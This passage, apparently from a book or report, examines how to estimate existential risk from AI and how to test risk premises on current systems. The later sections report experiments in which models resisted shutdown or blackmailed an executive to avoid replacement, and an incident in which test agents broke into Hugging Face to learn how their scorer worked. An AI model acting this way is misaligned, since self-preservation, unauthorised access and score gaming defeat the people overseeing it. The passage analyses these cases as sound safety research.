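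The safety case did have a gap. It relied on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be here to notice if they had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the argument and arrived at an even smaller risk, less than one in a trillion per year.

Adding independent arguments helps more than calculating a probability to more decimal places. The main safety analysis for black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider used three arguments. Black holes should evaporate; if they didn't, they should keep an electric charge that would make them show up in nature; and if they were both stable and neutral, the age of certain stars shows that they would grow too slowly to matter. If each argument independently had a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in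 a million. But arguments that share an assumption can fail together, as with the power-seeking theorems.

Some stated probabilities are too small for any argument to support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists behind the black-hole analysis spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance that his reasoning was wrong, and a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster in that case, the total risk would be $10^{-18}$, which is still negligible but $10^{22}$ times larger than $10^{-40}$.

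Ord and colleagues note that the effect is symmetrical, so doubt about an argument also lowers an extremely high estimate. In all the invented cases in the table, the assumed risk is 1 per cent if the model is wrong.

| Risk according to the model | Chance that the model is wrong | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | One in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| One in a million | One in 10 | 0.1% |
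| 10% | One in 10 | 9.1% |
| 99.9999% | One in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 99.9999% | One in 10 | 90.1% |

A one-in-ten chance of error is more believable for a model of superintelligence than one in a thousand. Suppose a company uses the off-switch game to calculate that its robot has a one-in-a-million chance of resisting shutdown. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the robot doesn't share its owner's goals, the calculation leaves out most of the risk. Someone who derives near-certain extinction from the assumption that an AI maximises a fixed utility function has the reverse problem, because the calculation leaves out most of the chance of survival. A moderate estimate changes little, because doubt about a model matters most when its answer is extreme.

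Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. For AI, people have described mechanisms in some detail, and the dispute is over how likely they are.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to put numbers on those mechanisms is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research or strategy, make plans, and understand how power works in the world. He splits the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

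| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
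| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes caused by power-seeking that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

He deliberately avoids relying on models of utility maximisation, so the only mathematics is multiplying the percentages, which come from his judgement. For example, for the third premise he weighs the difficulty of controlling a trained system's goals against the chance that testing will expose dangerous systems before anyone uses them. A reader persuaded by the objections to instrumental convergence could lower the fourth figure, and one impressed by recent growth in capability could raise the first. Raising the first to 100 per cent and leaving the others unchanged gives a result of 7.9 per cent.

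When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the resulting probability ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He calls the numbers unstable and says his main point is that the risk is disturbingly substantial.

### What multiplication can hide

Premises often depend on a common cause. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that governments cooperate on AI safety, and two premises of an argument each have an 80 per cent chance of being true if governments don't cooperate and a 20 per cent chance if they do. Each premise is 50 per cent likely overall, so multiplying gives a 25 per cent chance that both are true. But both are true 64 per cent of the time without cooperation and 4 per cent of the time with it, which averages 34 per cent.

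Multiplying the premises' probabilities works if each is conditional on the earlier premises and people estimate it correctly. If the first premise is true, there is an 80 per cent chance that governments aren't cooperating, so the probability of the second premise should rise from 50 to 68 per cent. The probability that both are true is then 50 per cent of 68 per cent, or 34 per cent. Carlsmith warns that people may find it hard to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true, and so fail to make this adjustment.

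He also warns that the result may depend on the number of premises. Someone reluctant to give any premise more than 90 per cent can reach at most 73 per cent with three premises and 28 per cent with twelve. To check for this, he rewrote his argument with three premises at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again give about 5 per cent. But he had tried to keep his answers consistent, so the agreement between the two versions is weak evidence that the original estimate was unbiased. A very short argument can also mislead by hiding how many separate things have to go wrong.

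Replacing each percentage with a range can also distort the result if the forecaster reports the median. Suppose she can't decide whether each of two independent premises has a probability of 20 or 80 per cent. The risk is the product of the two probabilities, which could be 4, 16, 16 or 64 per cent, with an average of 25 and a median of 16. The median makes the risk look smaller merely because she is unsure. If she instead lists two things that must both go right for humanity to survive, with the same ranges, the median chance of survival is 16 per cent, and her uncertainty makes the risk look larger. The average doesn't have this problem, and it is the figure that matters for weighing harms and benefits.

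Multiplying the probabilities of a fixed list of premises also leaves out the order of events. Suppose the list implies a 10 per cent risk if nothing intervenes. Suppose also that the catastrophe would come at a random moment in the next 20 years, and that researchers will find a lasting way to make AI safe at a random moment in the next 30. The researchers would be first a third of the time, which cuts the risk to 6.7 per cent. Another disaster, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, could also come first and lower the risk from AI.

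It isn't clear that Carlsmith should make the same reduction. In explaining his 40 per cent for the third premise, he mentions that 50 years is a long time to make progress on safety. If the 40 per cent already includes the chance that researchers will succeed in time, reducing the total again would count that chance twice. Including the timing in the model would at least make the assumption explicit.

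### From Cohen's theorem to 39 per cent

The AI researcher Michael Cohen begins with a conditional result. He had earlier published a peer-reviewed paper with six assumptions from which, he argues, it follows that a sufficiently advanced AI pursuing a long-term goal in an unfamiliar environment would kill everyone. Cohen, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, then estimates how likely humanity is to avoid the situation that the theorem describes. He lists five routes to survival and gives each a probability that he considers generous:

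- Governments pass and enforce laws against dangerous AI (20 per cent).
- Some group stops everybody else, using only weaker AI or conventional means (15 per cent).
- Some group does so with a very advanced AI that breaks at least one of the six assumptions (13 per cent).
- Hardly anybody ever runs dangerously advanced AI carelessly (3 per cent).
- Many people do, but at least one assumption fails for every such system (10 per cent).

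The chances that each of the five routes would work add up to 61 per cent, which leaves at least 39 per cent for catastrophe. Adding them gives the highest possible chance of avoiding catastrophe, because it assumes that no two routes would work in the same future. If the routes were independent, the chance that all five would fail would be 52 per cent.

The last figure looks low, but a single system could be enough to kill everyone. If 20 systems each had an independent 90 per cent chance of breaking an assumption, the chance that all 20 would break one is only 12 per cent. But the systems may not be independent, because developers copy one another's methods. An assumption that fails for one system could well fail for all.

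Critics dispute the first assumption, that such an AI will form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human. They argue that an agent might never form hypotheses about where reward comes from, because the rewards used in training need not become its goals. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each, and has to work out what earns points in order to do well. This is a good reply for agents that must learn new goals quickly, but an agent could have this skill in games without treating everything else it does as a way to earn points.

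Passing peer review is some evidence that Cohen's derivation is valid, but not that his five routes to survival are the only ones. If overlooked routes add 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, the risk falls from 39 to 29 per cent. Cohen also treats catastrophe as certain if all five routes fail. If there is a one-in-five chance that this assumption is wrong, and even odds of survival if it is, the risk falls from 39 to 35 per cent. Overlooking a route to survival makes Cohen's estimate too high, whereas Carlsmith lists what must go wrong, so overlooking a route to catastrophe makes his too low.

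The two figures are also estimates of different things, so some of the gap between 5 and 39 per cent does not come from disagreement. Cohen assumes that somebody deploys human-level AI by 2070 and sets no deadline for the catastrophe, while Carlsmith counts only a catastrophe that happens by 2070.

### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from survival. They describe four ways in which humanity could last for thousands of years:

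- *Technical plateau*: extremely powerful AI turns out to be too hard to build.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research.
- *Alignment*: powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each calculated assuming the earlier stories have failed. "Destroyed" here includes near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices.

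| Chance that each story succeeds | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|
| 90% each | 0.01% |
| 50% each | 6.25% |
| 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
| 10% each | 65.6% |

The chance of destruction differs by a factor of 6,561 between the first and last rows. Cappelen and colleagues describe this as a difference in the chance of survival, but the chances of survival, 99.99 and 34 per cent, differ only about threefold. They also say that success rates between 5 and 25 per cent imply a risk of roughly 24 to 81 per cent, but the lower figure should be 32 per cent (0.75 to the fourth power). Neither slip affects their main argument, but both show why readers should allow for errors in longer calculations.

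Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5 per cent or so. Suppose there is at most an 80 per cent chance that a plateau saves humanity by keeping AI from becoming extremely powerful. That leaves at least a 20 per cent chance of extremely powerful AI, so to keep the total risk to 5 per cent or less, alignment or oversight must then succeed at least 75 per cent of the time. The arithmetic is right, but someone who thinks a plateau is 95 per cent likely can keep the risk that low without any confidence in alignment or oversight. Cappelen and colleagues can answer that a plateau would have to hold for thousands of years. She could reply that nobody has good grounds for any of these numbers over such a long period.

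The philosopher Marco Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that someone with no reason to favour any outcome over another should put the risk higher than the model first suggests, because of how the model's layers are related. An invented example with three starting points that all look neutral shows how much the structure can matter. Treating each of the four stories as a fair coin toss gives a 6.25 per cent risk. Treating the four stories and destruction as five equally likely outcomes gives 20 per cent, and treating survival and destruction as equally likely gives 50 per cent.

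Grossi also separates risk from two kinds of uncertainty that affect any such estimate. *Option uncertainty* is about what a choice would lead to, such as whether a ban on research would make AI safer or drive it into secret laboratories. *State-space uncertainty* is about which possibilities exist. Cappelen and colleagues allow for a fifth category of "other survival stories" but leave it to the reader to add. Giving that category a 50 per cent chance of success would halve every risk in the table, but nobody can estimate the chance for a story that nobody has thought of.

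### Should anybody put a number on it?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of earlier crashes, but there is no record of earlier extinctions by AI. There is also no well-tested theory for calculating the chance, like the one used to predict an asteroid's path. They think these probabilities are therefore personal judgements, which look more scientific than they are when expressed as numbers.

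Experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to one survey question about human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The median was 5 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Kauk then put the question to 241 language models, whose median was 10 per cent and whose middle 90 per cent had a much narrower range, from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. He doubts that these are independent judgements, since the models have probably learned from published surveys and other people's writing. The models' agreement could give a false impression that the experts agree.

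Carlsmith defends stating numbers because phrases such as "significant risk" are worse. Two people can both call a risk significant without discovering that one means 1 per cent and the other means 40. Giving each premise a percentage also lets a critic say which one she disputes and by how much.

Governments also can't avoid the problem by refusing to estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster before its last launch without any large statistical trials. Rough and disputed probabilities from experts are common in risk management, and there is no alternative to them when doing nothing is one of the options. A minister who ignores every estimate because none is reliable is in effect treating the risk as zero, an estimate that nobody has defended.

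Whether a rough estimate of the risk is good enough depends on the decision. In Jones's single gamble, a society with a gamma of 2 should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood, so it can't settle whether to take that gamble. Other decisions are the same across a wide range of estimates. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk, and a life is worth $10 million. The measure is worth $100,000 per person if the risk is 10 per cent, and still worth $100 if the risk is 0.01 per cent. If it costs $50 per person, a government should buy it on either estimate. If it costs $5,000, the decision depends on the estimate, and whoever proposes the measure should have to defend that estimate premise by premise.

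## Can the premises be tested on existing AI systems?

Carlsmith and Cohen had to judge how likely their premises were. Some of those premises concern how AI systems choose and act, which researchers can now study by experimenting on existing systems. Scientists who model groundwater and rocks faced the same task decades ago, with models whose predictions about the distant future nobody could check.

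In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) discuss models of the kind used to judge whether a nuclear waste site would be safe. They argue that modellers often committed a logical fallacy, *affirming the consequent*, by calling a model "verified" once its predictions matched observations. Suppose an author promises to stay at home if it rains. A friend who finds her at home can't conclude that it is raining, because she might also have stayed in on a sunny day. Likewise, a model with false premises can predict correctly, sometimes because two errors cancel out.

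A failed prediction is no easier to interpret, as the forecasts of AI capability showed. Modellers can also make a prediction succeed by adjusting the model until it matches the data. Some hydrologists fit a model to half of their data and test it on the other half. If the model does badly, they usually adjust it again, after which the second half can no longer serve as a test.

Evidence can still favour one premise over a rival. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are two premises and $E$ is an observation, then

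$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

A robot that keeps working after somebody asks it to stop may have a goal that favours staying on, or it may have wrongly assumed that its task mattered more than the request. If both premises predict this behaviour equally well, observing it doesn't change the odds between them. A test is more useful when the premises predict different results. Suppose an engineer tells the robot that a request to stop overrides the task. She thinks the robot would now stop with a probability of 90 per cent if it had misunderstood, and 30 per cent if its goal favours staying on, since it might comply while people are watching. If she started with even odds, they become 3 to 1 in favour of misunderstanding if the robot stops, and 7 to 1 in favour of the goal if it carries on.

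### Do AI systems have stable utility functions?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function can describe a language model's choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring them to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to cancel any bias towards one letter.

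They then fitted a utility with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ to each outcome. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divided the gap between the means by the combined spread:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The chance that the model chooses $x$ is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of $d$. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84 per cent of the time.

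The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three options produced a cycle like the purchasing system's preferences among three vans. Coin tosses would produce one a quarter of the time. Larger models also assigned gambles values closer to their expected utility. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some fitted values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

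These results refute the claim that models answer such questions arbitrarily. They are weaker evidence for a stable utility function, partly because a model that must choose A or B cannot show that it lacks a preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that high-level results from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could also declare itself indifferent. In the paper's wider experiments, which used opinion surveys, listing the answers in reverse order or asking for a number instead of words often changed models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

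Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models without a clear preference often picked the same letter regardless of the order of the options. They interpret this as expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders turns it into an even split. The averaging made their fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices, which supports this interpretation. But an even split could also come from the incomplete preferences that Thornley hopes to build into machines. As in the example of the scratched van, researchers might be able to distinguish the two by making one option slightly better and checking whether the split stays even.

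### The same question in a school essay

*Utility Engineering* also reports that the fitted utilities barely changed when questions were translated, punctuation was altered or irrelevant software logs were included. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task during which a model makes its choice, which is more relevant to how people use AI. They gave five models the same choices in five contexts: with no stated task, and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each model chose between every pair of 50 outcomes 20 times in each context, making 122,500 choices in total.

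The ranking of outcomes stayed broadly the same across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. But about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts by more than chance would explain. The rate at which a model traded one outcome for another also varied between contexts, and for the median pair the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest.

A factor of that size matters for any model that relies on expected utility. Suppose an AI values outcome $B$ at 1.5 times outcome $A$ in one context and 3.7 times in another. It can either take $A$ for certain or toss a coin, getting $B$ if it wins and no change if it loses. The coin toss is worth 0.75 times $A$ in the first context and 1.85 times $A$ in the second, so the AI takes $A$ in the first and tosses the coin in the second, even though it ranks $B$ above $A$ in both.

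Trhlik and colleagues also checked whether ordinary noise could explain such shifts. In a companion experiment, one model compared countries on qualities such as beauty and democracy. A change of context made a significant difference in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 10 per cent for paraphrasing and 5 per cent for varying the randomness of the model's output. The results don't establish whether the model's preferences change or only its prediction of what the user wants to read. Either would make its behaviour in a new situation harder to predict.

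A utility function could still fit the observed behaviour if the context were part of the outcome, so that saving a life in a school essay and saving one in a news article counted as different outcomes. But the function that makes a twitching robot a perfect maximiser also fits the robot's behaviour, and neither function predicts behaviour in a context nobody has tried.

Reassuring formal models also need consistent values, since the robot in the off-switch game has to estimate what a human wants. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six language models for numerical judgements of a person's preferences, such as how much she would pay for an item. In their examples with flights, flats and hotels, the inconsistencies were large and persistent, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers. This suggests that a robot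 could try to maximise a person's utility and still rely on inconsistent estimates of it. The finding doesn't bear on whether language models have goals of their own, because the questions were about someone else's preferences.

### Preferences that do no work

A utility function predicts danger only if it affects what an AI does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. The utilities they fitted to each model's choices correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of other language models compared the two entries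 without seeing what the sponsor had offered.

If the fitted utilities motivated the models, the models should have written better entries for outcomes they ranked high. Those entries won 51.2 per cent of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

A null result could also mean that the models were already doing their best, or that the judges couldn't recognise better work. Zhou and Ackerman ruled out both by simply urging the models to try hard. Entries written with this instruction won 77 per cent of comparisons, and the effect was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models also took the sponsor into account. When the prize would fund something plainly harmful, their entries won only about 40 per cent of comparisons against entries written with no sponsor.

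This is good evidence against inferring motives from answers to A-or-B questions, though it covers only the quality of short pieces of writing. A model might still act on its ranking when it directly chooses an outcome, as in the museum question. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier study in which models' preferences did predict which requests they refused and what advice they gave about donations.

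In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues propose a test closer to real decisions. They ask a model how likely each possibility is, record what it decides, and work out how bad each kind of error would have to be for that decision to be the best one. Suppose a model recommends treatment whenever it puts the chance of a disease above 20 per cent. That threshold is the best one if a missed case is four times as bad as a needless treatment. If the same ratio explained the model's decisions about other patients and in other hospitals, that would be stronger evidence of a stable utility function than a consistent ranking of kayaks and asteroids.

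### Do capable agents resist shutdown?

The permutation count in the power-seeking theorems doesn't show which goals AI systems will have. Mazeika and colleagues provide some evidence by scoring outcomes for how much power each would give an AI. The utilities models assigned to these outcomes rose moderately with non-coercive power, and this tendency was no stronger in larger models. Larger models generally ranked coercive power lower, although a few capable ones did not.

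The researchers also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended to rank such futures lower when the reversal was severe. The researchers call this a decline in *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction, but add that it doesn't indicate present models actively resist changes to their values. Trhlik and colleagues report that context matters here too. When the choice was part of a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

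Experiments on behaviour are more direct. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit organisation, gave language models simple problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, in up to 97 per cent of runs in some conditions, and some interfered with it even when told not to. Their behaviour depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, including how clear the instruction to allow shutdown was and whether there was any hint that their own survival was at stake.

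Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, argued that the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted. When they added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. This favours misunderstanding over a goal of staying on, by the reasoning about the robot that keeps working. Palisade's cases of interference despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown are evidence against misunderstanding, so ambiguity may not explain everything.

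The same year, Anthropic published a different kind of experiment, in which models acted as email agents for fictional companies and some learned that an executive was about to replace them. Many resorted to blackmail. In a control version without the replacement or any conflict over goals, blackmail nearly disappeared, so the threat or the conflict seems to have caused it. Critics replied that the story was so contrived that the models may have been playing the part it suggested. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was a test. This is some evidence that the models were not deliberately acting out a role, but a model continuing a fictional story might also write that the events are real.

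Palisade suggested another explanation, that training on mathematics and programming rewards models for getting around obstacles to finishing a task. Each explanation leads to predictions that an experiment could contradict.

| Explanation | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model has a goal that favours staying on | It lets people shut it down whenever it has no unfinished task |
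| The instructions conflict | It still interferes after a clear statement that shutdown takes priority |
| The model is playing a part | It interferes just as often in a dull setting that suggests no drama |
| Training rewards finishing tasks | It interferes with shutdown but leaves other obstacles alone |

Several explanations may be partly right, and different ones may be right for different models. A machine that resists shutdown to finish a spreadsheet is a hazard whatever the explanation, but the explanation matters for the forecast. Clearer instructions might clear up a misunderstanding, while a tendency that comes from training could get stronger with more training of the same kind.

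### Power or a better score?

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was real rather than part of a fictional scenario. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into the company's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked rather than stealing the answers.

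On that account, the agents were pursuing a high score on their test, and power over Hugging Face was at most a means to it. This fits the weaker form of instrumental convergence, since access to other people's computers is useful for many goals, including a high score. It doesn't establish Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which requires agents to pursue such means until humanity permanently loses control. Investigators would want to know what agents do with their access once they understand the scorer. Agents that valued power more generally would try to keep or extend that access even when it could no longer help their score.

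The motive is also harder to establish than the break-in, because an agent's messages and written reasoning may not show everything that influenced its actions. The agents were taking the same kind of test and could read one another's messages, so a few may have led the rest to join. The attack therefore doesn't provide 700 independent pieces of evidence, and a 58 per cent participation rate doesn't mean that a lone agent would attack 58 per cent of the time.

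The incident does refute the assumption that agents will stay within a test's limits unless told to leave. A safety argument that relied on it has to be rewritten, whatever the motive was.

### From these systems to more capable ones

Oreskes and colleagues give two reasons why a model that fits present data may fail later. An error too small to notice over a short period can grow over a long one, and the system may change. They cite a review of five studies that went back to check the forecasts of groundwater models, none of which had been accurate.

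Trends across existing AI models give some guidance, but they support different predictions. *Utility Engineering* found that larger models had more consistent preferences. Trhlik and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of their five models, was the most sensitive to context and the smallest was the least, though five models are too few to establish a trend. Both findings can be true if capable models are consistent within each context and also better at adapting to it. A forecaster would predict machines with a single fixed set of goals from the first trend alone, but machines whose goals depend on the job from the second.

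More capable systems may also be better at recognising tests. If a weak model never interferes with its off switch during tests, that is fairly good evidence that it accepts shutdown. The same result from a model that can recognise tests fits both the premise that it accepts shutdown in general and the premise that it does so only during tests.

Evidence about what causes interference should apply to future models better than evidence about how often it occurs. A finding that current models interfere in 10 per cent of runs is weak evidence of how often their successors will. But if researchers found that a training method produced interference in many models of different sizes, and that removing the method ended it, they would have reason to expect interference from the next model trained that way. Varied tests help for a similar reason. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the more numerous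 and diverse a model's successful predictions are, the more probable it is that its underlying picture is right.

### Writing the premises down

Oreskes and colleagues argue that when public safety is at stake, modellers must show how closely a model corresponds to the world and where the correspondence ends. Three recent proposals would make AI developers do something similar, for example if a company cited the off-switch game as evidence that people will be able to turn off its new robot.

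Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, would have the company list the idealisations and simplifications in its argument (*felicitous falsehoods*) and show that each is "true enough" for the decision. The company would also look for *defeaters*, reasons or evidence that would undermine a claim. For example, it might list the simplification that the robot aims only at what its owner wants, cite its evidence, and name a defeater, such as a test in which the robot ignored a clear request to stop. The person who approves the robot would sign a statement of what she understands and what she doesn't, and would be tested on whether she can explain, predict and challenge the argument.

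Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on the argument of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it applies to both reassuring and alarming arguments. They found that looking for these falsehoods led them to change the safety argument and the system itself. They have not yet given anyone the tests of understanding. The method also can't ensure that people judge an entry correctly. Kelvin could have listed the Earth's rigidity, cited the tides as evidence, and called it true enough. But Perry would have seen where to object if the entry had included the period over which that rigidity had been tested.

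*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for research papers. The code is meant to make claims easy for outsiders to check and doesn't certify any system as safe. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations and none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is tiny, Navaie coded it alone, and it covered experimental fields such as red-teaming, where people attack a system to find its faults. For the off-switch result, the code would require someone outside the company to check both the proof and the evidence that this robot meets the proof's assumptions. It would also require a structured list of uncertainties, with figures for the remaining risk, instead of just a general paragraph on limitations.

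*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers describe each causal path from a hazard to a harm, then estimate its likelihood and severity, including how the steps depend on one another. Independent experts would audit the result, and a regulator would compare it with a limit fixed in advance. Under this approach, a theorem would support one step on one path. A capability measurement, such as METR's time horizon, would be an input to the estimate rather than a measure of risk.

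The limit gives a practical use to Ord and colleagues' point that total risk has to include the chance that the argument is flawed. Suppose a regulator allows a 0.1 per cent risk of serious harm, and a company calculates a risk of 0.05 per cent on the premise that its robot shares its owner's goals. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the premise is false, and a 20 per cent risk of harm in that case, the total risk is about 0.25 per cent, which is over the limit. The company could meet the limit by finding better evidence for the premise or by adding a safeguard that works even if the premise is false. Proving the theorem again would not make the premise more likely to be true.
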